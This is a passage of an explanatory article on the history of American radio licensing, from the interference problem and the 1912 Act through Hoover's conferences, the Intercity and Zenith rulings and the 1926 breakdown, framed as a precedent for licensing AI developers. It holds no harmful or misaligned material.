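# The Radio Act of 1927 and federal licensing of broadcasters, as a precedent for licensing AI developers

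## Why do radio stations interfere, and what did the law say before 1927?

The Radio Act of 1927 put American broadcasting under federal licensing. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission (FRC) and barred anyone from transmitting without a license, which the commission was to grant only if the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." Both sides of the debate over whether government should license the companies building the most capable AI systems cite the Act. *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2026), by the retired engineer Bob Topper, treats it as the model for a new AI regulator. Tom Wheeler chaired the FRC's successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that licenses Congress meant to protect the public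 came to protect the firms that held them.

Radio licensing began because two stations on the same frequency can ruin each other's reception even when they are hundreds of miles apart.

### Wavelength, frequency and the whistle

A radio transmitter sends out a wave that oscillates a fixed number of times per second. That number is its frequency, measured in hertz; a thousand hertz make a kilohertz (kHz), which documents of the 1920s call a kilocycle. The wavelength is the distance from one crest of the wave to the next. All radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so either number gives the other:

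frequency in kHz ≈ 300,000 ÷ wavelength in meters

Early regulations specified wavelengths in meters and later ones specified frequencies in kilocycles (now called kilohertz), so the same rule can look like two different ones. In December 1921, for example, the Commerce Department set aside a wavelength of 360 meters for broadcasts of entertainment. Shorter waves have higher frequencies, and dividing 300,000 by the wavelength in meters gives the frequency in kilohertz, which for 360 meters is about 833 kHz.

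An AM (amplitude modulation) station transmits a steady wave, called the carrier, and varies its strength to match the sound being sent. The receiver ignores the carrier's rapid oscillation and turns the slower changes in its strength back into sound. Suppose a receiver picks up the carrier of the station a listener has tuned to, along with a weaker carrier that differs in frequency by 1,000 hertz. The two waves move in and out of step 1,000 times a second. They add together when in step and partly cancel when out of step, so their combined strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second. The receiver turns this variation into sound too, producing a 1,000-hertz whistle. Engineers call this heterodyne interference, and the pitch of the whistle equals the difference between the two carrier frequencies.

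Stations nominally on the same frequency also produced the effect, because their equipment drifted. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, reprints an August 1928 statement in which the FRC called a tolerance of 500 cycles (hertz) "very lenient." Two stations within that tolerance could still be 1,000 hertz apart if they drifted in opposite directions.

The whistle also explains why a station interferes with others far beyond the area it serves. A signal must be much stronger than static and every competing signal to give good service, but it can spoil another station's service at a small fraction of that station's strength. A carrier one-twentieth as strong as the wanted one (one four-hundredth of its power) makes the combined strength vary by 5 percent in each direction, which is enough to produce a steady tone behind speech or quiet music. The distant station's own program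 is much too faint to follow, so the listener hears only the whistle.

In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, Wilkerson (1929), a federal judge in Chicago, called the area where listeners can follow a station its "service area" and the much larger area where it can only cause interference its "nuisance area." He also described cross-talk, in which the listener hears two programs at once, and blanketing, in which one program wipes out the other. Heterodyne interference carried farthest. The engineering evidence before him indicated that a 5,000-watt station could make its channel unusable for others anywhere in the United States, at least some of the time, and that even a 50-watt station would almost certainly cause interference beyond its own state's borders.

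A table in Radio Broadcast's *The Low-Power Stations Plead Their Case*, a magazine article of 1928, put numbers on the gap:

| Station power (watts) | Radius of satisfactory reception (miles) | Minimum distance between stations on one channel (miles) | Stations per channel in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 500 | 13 |
| 500 | 65 | 1,250 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 160 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 360 | 6,000 or more | 1 |

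The required spacing is about twenty times the useful radius at every level of power. (The figure of 1.5 reflects that two 5,000-watt stations could share a channel only from opposite corners of the country.) These are averages from a book on radio in sales promotion, and Wilkerson warned that nobody could draw either area more than approximately. But the disputes that reached the courts show a similar pattern. *Reading Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931) records a finding that two 500-watt stations in Reading, Pennsylvania, and Bangor, Maine, about 470 miles apart, would whistle over each other. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1930) accepted an engineer's forecast of serious interference between Abilene and St. Louis, roughly 690 miles apart. In a talk that Radio Broadcast printed in 1928, a speaker on the Newark station WOR complained that interference with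 a station in Missouri caused "heterodyne moans and howls" that spoiled WOR's programs 30 to 35 miles from its own transmitter.

Interference is worse at night, and stations that come in clearly at noon may be unlistenable by evening. By day, AM signals travel mainly along the ground, and even the most powerful stations give useful service to no more than about 100 miles, according to the FCC's *Why AM Radio Stations Must Reduce Power, Change Operations, or Cease Operations*. After sunset, electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere begin to reflect AM waves back to earth hundreds of miles away. A 50,000-watt station with a channel to itself at night can serve listeners within about 750 miles. The signal of a station that shares its channel travels just as far, but at that distance it mostly causes interference.

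### Ninety-six channels

The remedy for the whistle between carriers is to space them farther apart. At a separation of 10 kHz, the whistle is at 10,000 hertz, near the top of human hearing and beyond what most receivers of the time could reproduce. After its first public hearings, where witnesses strongly opposed a cut to 7 kHz, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) concluded that 10 kHz was "absolutely necessary". A year later, the Federal Radio Commission (1928) described even 10 kHz as a compromise with good reception.

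The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kHz. With a channel every 10 kHz, including one at each end, it held 96 channels. Six were reserved for Canada, which left 90 for American stations, 11 of them shared with Canadian ones, though counts from 1925 to 1927 usually give 89. The commission could not easily add more, because other services already crowded the frequencies above and below the band, and the radio engineers and manufacturers who appeared at the 1927 hearings all opposed widening it.

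The scheme worked only if every station kept to it. A station broadcasting halfway between two channels was 5 kHz from each and caused a whistle on both, so it spoiled three frequencies instead of one.

The number of stations that 96 channels could hold depends on how powerful the stations are. Radio Broadcast worked out the two extremes for the 89 American channels. If every station used 50 watts, 1,157 would fit, but half the country's area would have no satisfactory reception and the other half would have only one station to listen to. If every station used 50,000 watts, only 89 would fit, but every listener in the country could receive about twelve satisfactorily. The magazine leaned toward high power, but its arithmetic doesn't depend on that preference. When the FRC took office in 1927, it found 732 stations, a little over eight for each of the 89 channels. Some shared a channel by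 broadcasting at different hours, but by the magazine's figures, a channel could carry eight at once only if nearly all were very weak.

The shortage also has an economic cause. Aitken (1994), in *Allocating the Spectrum*, points out that frequencies are scarce partly because of physical limits and the state of technology, and partly because there are never enough to give everyone all they want for free. Frequencies were free in the United States throughout the 1920s, so either the government or a market had to ration them, and the statute then in force provided for neither.

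### The Radio Act of 1912

That statute was written when radio meant Morse code between ships and the shore. Congress had first legislated in 1910, when it required larger passenger steamers to carry a radio that could reach 100 miles. The Radio Act of 1912 added a requirement for licenses. Popular accounts, such as Broadband Breakfast's *After the Titanic Sank, Congress Passed America’s First Major Radio Law* (2026), tie the Act to the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912. The two are connected, but it is easy to overstate the link, because the Senate had accepted an international radio convention that called on countries to license their stations twelve days before the ship sank. Kahn presents the Act as a measure to honor treaty obligations, and notes that a separate law of July 1912 dealt with the ships themselves, requiring backup power and a radio operator on duty at all times.

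The Act made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor (after 1913, the Secretary of Commerce). The maximum fine was $500, and the government could seize the equipment. Government stations needed no license, and neither did stations whose signals stayed within one state and did not interfere with the reception of signals from outside it.

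Congress then took the unusual step of writing nineteen detailed operating rules into the statute itself, leaving very little for an official to decide. Every station had to give distress calls absolute priority, stop sending when it heard one, and use no more power than its message needed. Near some naval stations, private stations had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The penalties were heavier for the offenses that worried legislators more. Breaking most of the technical rules cost a station's owner $100, while malicious interference could bring a $500 fine and a year in prison, and a fake distress call could bring $2,500 and five years.

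The Act had almost no rules on who could have a license and on what frequency, the question that mattered most later. The Secretary was to grant licenses "upon application therefor." Applicants had to be American citizens or companies incorporated in the United States, but the text gave the Secretary no ground for refusing one who qualified. It did not mention crowding, quality of service, or the possibility of more applicants than frequencies.

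The 1912 act was ambiguous about who chose a station's wavelengths. One section required each license to state the station's hours and the wavelengths it could use "for the prevention of interference," and an official could fairly read that as a power to choose the wavelengths. But the first of the act's nineteen rules had the station designate its own normal wavelength, and the second let it use others. All of these had to be outside the range from 600 to 1,600 meters, which was for government use. Federal courts eventually ruled against the Secretary both on refusing licenses, in the Intercity case of 1923, and on choosing wavelengths, in the Zenith case of 1926.

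A ship's operator sends a short message, listens for a reply and then stops transmitting, so many stations can share one wavelength by taking turns. Rules of courtesy and priority are enough for that kind of traffic, so it would be unfair to call the law's drafting careless. Broadband Breakfast's judgment that the system worked while ships and point-to-point messages dominated seems right. A broadcaster, however, transmits for hours to people who cannot answer, and wants the same evening hours as every other broadcaster.

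The Act accidentally helped determine where in the spectrum broadcasting would go. It confined amateurs and other private, non-commercial stations to wavelengths of 200 meters or less (1,500 kHz and up) and reserved the range above 600 meters (below 500 kHz) for the government. The broadcast band, 550 to 1,500 kHz, fills almost all of the gap between the two.

### Broadcasting arrives

In 1915 or 1916 David Sarnoff, a manager at the American Marconi company, proposed a "Radio Music Box" to bring concerts, lectures and baseball scores into the home. He expected the money to come from selling receivers, with a million sets at $75 each bringing in $75 million. His employer did not pursue the idea, and the First World War interrupted commercial radio. On November 2, 1920, the manufacturer Westinghouse put station KDKA in Pittsburgh on the air with the results of the presidential election. The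 broadcast carried no advertising. Most historians count it as the first commercial broadcast, although the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* notes that some radio experts dispute this.

By Kahn's count, fewer than 50 stations had joined KDKA on the air by the end of 1921, and a year later there were more than 500. At first they shared two or three wavelengths, so neighboring stations had to take turns by the hour.

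Most of the owners ran their stations as an accessory to their main work. Westinghouse and other manufacturers used them to create demand for receivers and parts. Department stores, newspapers and colleges also took out licenses, as did churches, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Early Regulations*. The telephone company AT&T instead sold airtime on its New York station, WEAF, to anyone who would pay. The first customer, on August 28, 1922, was a property company, which spent $50 on a talk urging New Yorkers to move to its apartments in Queens. Advertising spread through the mid-1920s, and by 1930 it was the normal way to pay for American radio, so a place on the dial that had cost its holder nothing had become a source of income.

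### Timeline, 1912 to 1943

- **August 13, 1912:** The Radio Act of 1912 becomes law.
- **November 2, 1920:** KDKA broadcasts the election returns.
- **1923:** In the Intercity case, an appeals court holds that the Secretary of Commerce must license every qualified applicant.
- **April 16, 1926:** In the Zenith case, a district court denies the Secretary power to hold a station to assigned frequencies and hours.
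- **July 8, 1926:** A Justice Department opinion reaches the same view.
- **December 8, 1926:** As a stopgap, Congress limits broadcasting licenses to 90 days and makes applicants waive any claim to own a wavelength.
- **February 23, 1927:** President Coolidge signs the Radio Act of 1927.
- **March 15, 1927:** The FRC holds its first meeting.
- **March 28, 1928:** The Davis Amendment orders an equal division of broadcasting facilities among five regional zones.
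- **August 30, 1928:** The FRC issues General Order 40, its plan for dividing up the channels.
- **June 19, 1934:** The Communications Act replaces the FRC with the FCC.
- **1941:** The FCC issues rules limiting the control of national networks over local stations.
- **May 10, 1943:** The Supreme Court upholds those rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*.

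## How did Hoover regulate radio without legal authority, and why did it fail?

Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921, and the 1912 Act was the only radio law he had. For the next five years he assigned wavelengths, hours and power to broadcasters anyway, mostly with their consent. This worked as long as he had spare wavelengths. It broke down in 1926, after one station ignored its assignment and won in court.

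### The first conference and the Intercity case

Hoover called the first of four national radio conferences in February 1922. Its thirteen members, most of them federal officials and engineers, assumed that he needed more power than existing law gave him. In their first resolution, printed in Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), they asked Congress for "adequate legal authority" over who could set up a station and how it operated.

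The members proposed that the Secretary use that authority to assign each broadcaster a specific wavelength and enough power for a set range: 600 miles for federal stations, 250 for public institutions such as universities, and 50 for private stations. He would set hours wherever stations were crowding each other and stop issuing licenses in a region once it had no free frequencies. The members also wanted an absolute ban on direct advertising.

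The plan assumed the airwaves had much more room than they did. It let two private stations share a wavelength if they were 150 miles apart, three times their range. According to figures Radio Broadcast published in 1928, the stations needed to be about twenty times their range apart.

Representative Wallace White, who had sat on the conference, introduced a bill that year, but Congress did not pass it. Hoover recalled decades later, in *Radio Gets A Policeman*, that broadcasters agreed in the meantime to treat him as an umpire, "no matter what the legal right may have been." None of the conference's three general resolutions mentions such a promise, so it was probably informal.

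Hoover had by then also tried refusing a license. The Intercity Radio Company had sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its license ran out on November 12, 1921, and Hoover refused to renew it. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923), he said he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government or private stations, and he believed the Act gave him discretion over whether to grant licenses. A trial court ordered him to issue the license, and the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld the order on February 5, 1923.

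The order was a writ of mandamus, which can make an official perform a fixed duty but cannot control a decision that the law leaves to the official's judgment. The case depended on whether Congress had left Hoover any judgment about who got a license. The court found that it had not. Congress had written the operating rules itself, and had aimed to minimize interference rather than prevent it. An Attorney General had told Hoover's predecessor in 1912 that the Act gave him "no general regulative power." The House committee behind the Act had compared its licenses to the papers that the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships to list them, not to choose among them.

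Hoover found the court's next remark more useful. The Secretary had to name a wavelength in each license, and he had discretion to pick the one "which, in his judgment, will result in the least possible interference." He could not refuse a license to a qualified applicant, but he could apparently decide which wavelength the applicant used. In March 1923 the appeals court allowed Hoover to take the case to the Supreme Court and suspended its order in the meantime. Three years later the Justice Department still treated the ruling as good law.

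### Wavelengths by agreement

The second conference met six weeks after the Intercity ruling, and its members disagreed with the court. Radio Service Bulletin's *Recommendations of the National Radio Committee* (1923) prints a resolution declaring that the "clear and manifest intent" of the 1912 Act was to let the department withhold or rescind licenses to prevent interference. The members hoped that another court would agree. Until one did, they wanted every manufacturer and broadcaster to receive a copy of the resolution and a request for "an agreement to abide by its provisions," so that voluntary promises would replace the power the appeals court had just denied.

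The department also made its new scheme easy to accept. Nearly every station had been crowded onto 360 meters, and the department now opened most of the range from 222 to 545 meters to broadcasting. Stations with 500 to 1,000 watts (Class B) could have wavelengths above 300 meters, and weaker ones (Class A) could have wavelengths below that. A station could stay on 360 meters as Class C if it put up with the interference, but the department would license no new stations there. Time magazine reported that the plan divided the country into five zones with ten Class B wavelengths each, and that broadcasters would have to keep to them "under penalty." The department used milder language in its own notice, which described offering wavelengths and working with station owners.

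By the third conference, in October 1924, the spare wavelengths were running out. Hoover said in his opening address, printed in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* (1924), that 57 of the 530 stations were in Class B. Only 23 of those had a wavelength to themselves or shared one with a station far enough away that both could broadcast at once. The other 34 had to share airtime with another station. Another 21 Class B stations were under construction, and owners were considering 25 more.

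The conference made more room by extending the band to 1,500 kHz and telling the department to move the remaining stations off 360 meters, which would free the surrounding frequencies for stronger stations. It also recommended that no more than two high-power stations in a locality share a frequency, so that none would have to give up more than half its time. It favored raising the 1,000-watt power limit somewhat but would allow 50,000-watt stations only as experiments. A committee then stayed on to work out new assignments with the department's chief radio supervisor, W. D. Terrell. Radio Age (1925) described the committee's first plan as tentative because it had to provide for stations not yet built.

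Hoover called all this an "experiment in industrial self-government" and said that the industry had followed the earlier recommendations "cheerfully and uncomplainingly." He had an interest in saying so, but broadcasters had good reasons to comply. A station that moved onto a neighbor's frequency spoiled its own reception as well as the neighbor's. Few owners were in broadcasting for the income. Hoover put the yearly cost of all American broadcasting at $10 million and said that it brought in almost nothing directly. At least 196 of the stations belonged to companies that made or sold radio equipment, sales of which had grown from a million dollars a year to a million dollars a day. These companies would lose far more if the public gave up on radio than if they had to accept an inconvenient wavelength.

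The department could also reward stations. A Class B license put a station among the stronger ones, and in return the station had to give up playing phonograph records. A committee quoted in the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) judged that this condition had achieved its purpose. So the department was already using wavelengths to influence programs, even though the third conference had asked it to leave programs alone.

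Hoover's department also used some coercion. By Hoover's account, an inspector sealed the Los Angeles station of the evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson after it repeatedly strayed from its wavelength, then persuaded her to hire a competent manager. Stations could not be sure that such actions were unlawful. The Intercity opinion seemed to support Hoover on wavelengths, and a subcommittee of the 1924 conference saw "no question as to the authority of the Department of Commerce" to select them.

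This success made a new law less likely. Hoover recalled members of Congress telling him, "It's working all right; why do you bother us?" His own position also changed over time. He recalled wanting more experience before anyone drafted a law, and in 1924 he said that voluntary rules might make further legislation largely unnecessary. But the conference he called in 1922 had asked for legislation at once, and he wrote an article for Radio Broadcast titled *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*.

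### The halt of November 1925

About 500 people came to the fourth conference, which opened on November 9, 1925. Hoover told them that the country had 578 stations, that all 89 wavelengths were in use, and that more than 175 applications were waiting. In a year, the number of stations with 500 watts or more had risen from 115 to 197, and their combined power from 67,500 watts to 236,500. Stations that had been able to share a wavelength could no longer do so at the higher power.

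Hoover considered two ways to fit in more stations and rejected both, saying, "We can no longer deal on the basis that there is room for everybody." Dividing the broadcasting hours among more stations would drive the best ones out of business, because a good station now cost $150,000 or more to build and as much as $100,000 a year to run, and most of that expense was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. Widening the band would have taken frequencies from the amateurs and put the new stations where most receivers could not tune.

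The conference agreed, and recommended that the department license no new stations until the number of stations had fallen. Hoover stopped issuing new broadcasting licenses that month. Less than three years earlier, the appeals court had told him that he had "no discretion whatever" to refuse a qualified applicant, and an industry vote could not change that. The halt would hold only if none of the 175 applicants sued.

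It favored stations already on the air. The National Association of Broadcasters wanted this protection to last, and told the conference that any future test for a license should give "due consideration" to existing stations and the services they had built up. Hoover was uneasy about going that far. He warned against freezing the current users of wavelengths in place regardless of the service they gave, because that would give each a monopoly.

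A ban on new licenses also makes old ones worth more, since buying a station becomes the only way to get one. People were already trading stations when the conference met. One of its committees discussed owners who kept licensed stations off the air to sell them, wavelength included, and the conference asked the department to examine such deals closely to prevent speculation. Another committee reasoned that if the government restricted the number of stations, each owner would hold "a right similar in value to a franchise" and ought to pay for it. It suggested fees of $25 to $5,000 a year. Economists call income a rent when it comes from the exclusion of rivals rather than from anything the owner does better. The government never collected the fee, so license holders kept the rent.

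Hoover also told the conference that he did not think one official should choose among broadcasters. He said that keeping signals apart was a job for a federal traffic policeman, but that deciding who should have the channels was "a very large discretionary or semijudicial function" in which local communities ought to have a large say. One of the conference's committees advised against setting up regional bodies for this, and the conference left that question open. But it did recommend that Congress give the licensing power to the Secretary. Hoover was already exercising that power, and one of his decisions was about to reach a court.

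### A license for Thursday nights

The Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer of receivers, ran station WJAZ at Mount Prospect, outside Chicago. The court's opinion in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) reprints the three-month license Zenith received on September 21, 1925. It allowed Zenith to broadcast on 332.4 meters on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Under the license, the Secretary could change the wavelength or the hours whenever he thought it necessary.

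Because of the Intercity ruling, Hoover could not refuse Zenith a license, so he gave it one for at most two hours a week, at the convenience of a much larger company. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other times on 329.5 meters, about one channel higher on the dial, a wavelength the United States had informally agreed to leave to Canada. The dates suggest a deliberate challenge. The first offense in the charges was on December 19, the day before the license expired. Six weeks earlier, an E. F. McDonald, presumably the Zenith president who became its co-defendant, had sat on the fourth conference's legislation committee.

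Zenith did not dispute the facts, so the court only had to decide whether they amounted to a crime. Section 1 of the Act made it a misdemeanor to operate a station except "under and in accordance with a license." The government argued that Zenith had violated Section 1 by breaking the terms of its license. Judge Wilkerson rejected that argument on April 16, 1926.

Wilkerson first considered the government's claim that it could set a station's hours. The government based this on Section 2, which said that a license must state the hours for which the station was "licensed for work." Wilkerson thought this more likely referred to the Act's rule on quarter-hour silences near naval stations, but he admitted that the text was ambiguous. The ambiguity counted in Zenith's favor because this was a criminal case, and courts read criminal statutes narrowly so that people are punished only for conduct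 that the law plainly covers.

If the government was right that the Secretary could divide time between Zenith and General Electric, Wilkerson asked, "what is the test or standard established by Congress" for doing it? The Act contained none. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an official only if it gives him a principle to follow, so a law that let Hoover prefer General Electric for any reason or none might well be unconstitutional. Courts usually choose a reading that avoids such a problem, so Wilkerson read the Act as giving Hoover no power to divide time and did not strike it down.

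Wilkerson's last argument was that the government had charged Zenith under the wrong part of the Act. The fifteenth of the Act's nineteen rules barred certain private stations from using wavelengths above 200 meters without special authority from the Secretary. Wilkerson thought this rule covered what Zenith had done, and it carried a $100 penalty instead of the heavier ones in Section 1. When a specific provision and a general one cover the same conduct, the specific one governs, especially if it is milder.

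Wilkerson concluded only that Sections 1 and 2 did not make Zenith's conduct a crime. He left open the possibility of a $100 penalty under the fifteenth rule, and the Act allowed the government to revoke a license for repeated violations. The Federal Judicial Center summarizes the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the Secretary had no authority to put conditions of his own on a license, and much of Wilkerson's reasoning supports that reading.

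The Chicago ruling was still hard to reconcile with Intercity. The Washington court had said that the Secretary could use his judgment in choosing a station's wavelength. The Chicago court held that a station committed no crime under Section 1 by leaving that wavelength, and doubted that Congress could give him such an open-ended power. Neither court had authority over the other. Strictly, the decisions were compatible, because Intercity concerned Hoover's duty to issue licenses and the Chicago case concerned his power to punish stations. Together, they left him having to license everyone and able to write a wavelength into each license, but unable to prosecute a station for ignoring it. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a notice in the journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, called the rulings "confusing" and reported that the department had asked the Attorney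 General to settle the matter.

### The opinion of July 8, 1926

Hoover had sent the Justice Department five questions on June 4. Acting Attorney General William Donovan answered them on July 8 in an opinion that Kahn reprints.

| Hoover's question | Donovan's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a broadcaster need a license? | Yes, and broadcasting without one is a crime. | The wording of the Act covers speech and music as well as Morse code. |
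| Can the Secretary assign wavelengths, hours and power? | He can designate one "normal" wavelength per station and enforce the quarter-hour silences near government stations. He cannot set power. | Congress wrote its own rules on all three and left almost nothing to an official. |
| Can a station use a wavelength that is not in its license? | Yes, outside the government's range of 600 to 1,600 meters. | The second of the nineteen rules lets stations use "other sending wave lengths." |
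| Can it ignore the hours and power in its license? | Yes, apart from the quarter-hour silences, if it does not interfere maliciously. | The Secretary had no power to impose those limits. |
| Can the Secretary limit how long a license lasts? | No. | Nothing in the Act provides for it. |

Donovan took away powers that the courts had left standing. Hoover had relied on the Intercity court's remark about choosing wavelengths, but Donovan said it applied only to a station's normal wavelength, and that under the second rule the station could use others as it pleased. Zenith's license shows how little power that left Hoover. It gave the station's normal wavelength as 715 meters and listed 332.4 meters, where Zenith was supposed to broadcast its programs, as an additional one, so control over the normal wavelength would not have affected its programs.

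Donovan also ruled out the $100 penalty. The fifteenth rule exempted stations engaged in "bona fide commercial business by radio communication," and he concluded that broadcasting was such a business. This was open to argument because, as Kahn points out, many stations in 1926 carried no advertising and did not operate as commercial enterprises. A more sympathetic lawyer could have argued that the rule covered at least those stations. But Donovan wrote that the Act was inadequate for broadcasting and that any control would have to come from new legislation.

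Congress had just failed to pass a new radio law. The House had passed a bill in March and the Senate had passed a different one on July 2. The next day, negotiators reported that they could not reconcile the two before the session ended, and Congress did not return until December.

Hoover did not contest the opinion, which was legal advice and not a judgment he could appeal. An appeal in the Zenith case was also unlikely, because the case had ended in what amounted to an acquittal, which the government ordinarily cannot appeal. To get a ruling from a higher court, he would have needed the Justice Department to prosecute another station, preferably outside Wilkerson's district, but the department had just said that such a station was breaking no law.

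Hoover gave up enforcing the assignments and urged the industry to regulate itself. He had been asking broadcasters to do this since 1922, but they now had the government's written opinion that they could depart from their assigned hours and power "with impunity." Historians disagree about whether he welcomed the breakdown as a way of forcing Congress to act.

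## Was the disorder of 1926 a failure of the market or of the law?

After Donovan's opinion, the Commerce Department had to license every qualified applicant and could not hold any of them to a frequency, a schedule or a power level. In the Red Lion case of 1969, the Supreme Court treated the disorder that followed as proof that broadcasting needs government control. It wrote that before 1927 frequencies were "left entirely to the private sector, and the result was chaos." The economist Thomas Hazlett quotes and rejects that sentence in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). He argues that private broadcasters had managed well until the government stopped protecting anyone's frequency, and that Congress knew this when it chose licensing.

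### Seven months without enforceable assignments

Hazlett quotes a December 1926 magazine report that about 75 new stations had appeared since July and about as many older ones had changed wavelength. According to official counts the Federal Radio Commission published the next year, 129 of the country's 732 stations were broadcasting between the authorized channels when the Radio Act took effect. Many stations were only 1 to 5 kHz from another station's frequency, close enough to cause an audible whistle. The commission also found 41 stations on or overlapping the six channels left to Canada. Hoover had counted 578 stations in November 1925, when he stopped licensing new ones, so most of the net gain of 154 probably came after July 1926.

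According to the December report, listeners could often still find a favorite station, but they heard it through "disturbing squeals, whistles, or jumbled words." *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927), a page of news and comment in Radio Broadcast, mentions new instruments for holding stations to their exact frequencies. It raises the possibility that they had come too late, since keeping to an assigned frequency had "gone quite out of fashion."

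Stations that left their channels caused only part of the disorder. If all 129 had gone back, 732 stations would still have been sharing 89 channels. But the overcrowding also had a legal cause. A license was free, the Secretary could not refuse one, and it did not protect its holder from new stations. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons: when anyone can use a resource for free, each user gains by taking more and bears only a small part of the damage.

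Before July 1926, broadcasters bought and sold channels much as people buy and sell land. Early that year, Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, told senators that the department treated a station's buyer as "stepping into the shoes of the licensee." WRC and WCAP, two Washington stations that shared a wavelength, divided the hours between themselves, and WRC eventually bought WCAP's share. When AT&T sold WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for $1 million in 1926, $200,000 of the price was for physical assets and $800,000 was for a channel that the government had given away.

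Hazlett is right that this was a working market, but it depended on Hoover keeping newcomers out, which he had no power to do under the Intercity ruling. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license and learned in January 1926 that no channels were left. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that year that buying a station would have cost the federation $250,000. Official protection of occupied channels collapsed in July, so the disorder is better described as a failure of law than of the market. What kind of law was needed is still an open question, because courts can also keep a newcomer off an occupied channel, as one did in Chicago.

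### *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves*

The Chicago Daily Tribune owned station WGN and printed its programs in the paper each day. According to Moultry's case brief, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, WGN had used a wavelength of 302.8 meters (about 990 kHz) since December 1925 and had more than 500,000 listeners, mostly in Chicago. In September 1926 another Chicago station, WGES, moved to a frequency close to WGN's. The Tribune said stations within 100 miles of each other needed to be at least 50 kHz apart, and it asked the Circuit Court of Cook County to keep WGES at least that far from WGN's frequency.

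Fifty kilohertz is five times the spacing between channels. Stations in the same city needed the wider gap because a receiver a few miles from two powerful transmitters could not tune sharply enough to receive one without the other. The station's owners replied that 40 kHz would prevent most of the interference and that listeners' poor receivers caused the rest. They also argued that the Radio Act of 1912 left state courts no authority over the dispute, and that nobody could have private control of a wavelength.

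The court issued a temporary injunction on October 9, and on November 17 Judge Francis Wilson refused to lift it. He conceded that the situation was "new and novel" and reasoned from older kinds of property. Courts had once seen no property in a business's name or sign, he wrote, but had come to protect a name if its owner had used it to build up a trade that the public recognized. WGN had done the same with a wavelength. It had spent money on the station, and listeners had learned where on the dial to find it. Wilson also compared a broadcaster's claim to riparian rights, the rights that landowners along a stream have in its water.

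Wilson also relied on the industry's habits. Chicago stations did not broadcast during one another's hours, and all went silent one night a week so that listeners could try to pick up distant stations. Owners bought and sold wavelengths. Wilson concluded that in these circumstances "priority of time creates a superiority in right," and ordered the newcomer to stay 50 kHz away until a final hearing. The following year, the Federal Radio Commission chose the same separation for stations in large cities.

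Radio Broadcast called the ruling "a most acceptable precedent," but admitted that it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. The New York station WHN soon hired John Hylan, a former mayor of the city, to sue WRNY over a steady whistle on WHN's programs. A federal court had meanwhile helped a station on other grounds in *Carmichael v. Anderson*, where two stations had agreed to divide the hours on one wavelength and one broke the agreement. The court held, as *Comment on Recent Decisions* reports, that an injunction could enforce a condition in a radio license. That holding is hard to reconcile with Donovan's view that a station could ignore the hours its license gave.

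*Oak Leaves* had little force as precedent, though, because it was a temporary order from one county's trial court and no other court had to follow it. A higher court might have agreed with the defendants that federal law already covered the subject. Wilson also had an easy case, since both stations were in the same city and one had clearly come first. Much of the interference in 1926 came from stations hundreds of miles away, and getting an injunction against them would have meant suing in another state, under whatever rule its courts preferred.

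Priority would also have been hard on Chicago's newer stations. With stations 50 kHz apart, the broadcast band has room for 20 in one city, and Chicago had more than 40. If the courts had applied Wilson's rule to all of them, the later arrivals would have had to share time, buy out an older station or close.

### The waiver of December 1926

The Senate section of the Congressional Record quickly reprinted the opinion, in December 1926 (pages 215 to 219), so senators could read its case for private rights while they worked on the radio bill. On December 8, a joint resolution opposing such rights became law.

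Congress's first enactment after the breakdown, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, dealt with ownership of the airwaves. It limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and other radio licenses to two years. Nobody could get or renew a license without signing a waiver of any right "to any wave length or to the use of the ether" based on an earlier license or earlier use. It set no rules on frequencies, hours, power or the number of stations, so it did nothing to stop the whistling interference.

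The waiver applied only "as against the United States." On that wording, a station that signed could still do as the Tribune had done and sue a rival that jumped onto its wavelength. The station gave up the argument that long use prevented the government from moving it or taking its channel away. The Radio Act repealed the resolution in February 1927 but required a similar waiver of every licensee.

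The dates suggest that the resolution was not an answer to Judge Wilson. Congress had almost certainly voted for the waiver about two months before WGES moved next to WGN. David Moss and Michael Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), relying on a book by Senator Clarence Dill, reports that the two houses hurried the resolution through because they had no time to reconcile their radio bills before the session ended. It places this at the end of 1926, but the session that ran out of time closed in early July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendar 69th Congress* lists the resolution among measures that had passed both houses and were waiting for the presiding officers to sign, which would explain the delay until December.

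In January 1926 Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska already had a bill before a Senate committee that would have made broadcasters disclaim any vested right in the ether. When Dill asked whether anyone was making such a claim, Howell said people were contemplating it and he wanted to force it "to the surface now, and not 25 years from now."

### A bargain with the incumbents?

The hearings of 1926 refute economists' long-standing explanation that Congress chose licensing by mistake, which Hazlett calls the "error theory." Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress failed to see that frequencies could be owned and sold like other scarce things. But senators at the hearings questioned Davis closely about the trade in stations and understood his answers. James Couzens of Michigan was aware of the trade and shocked by it.

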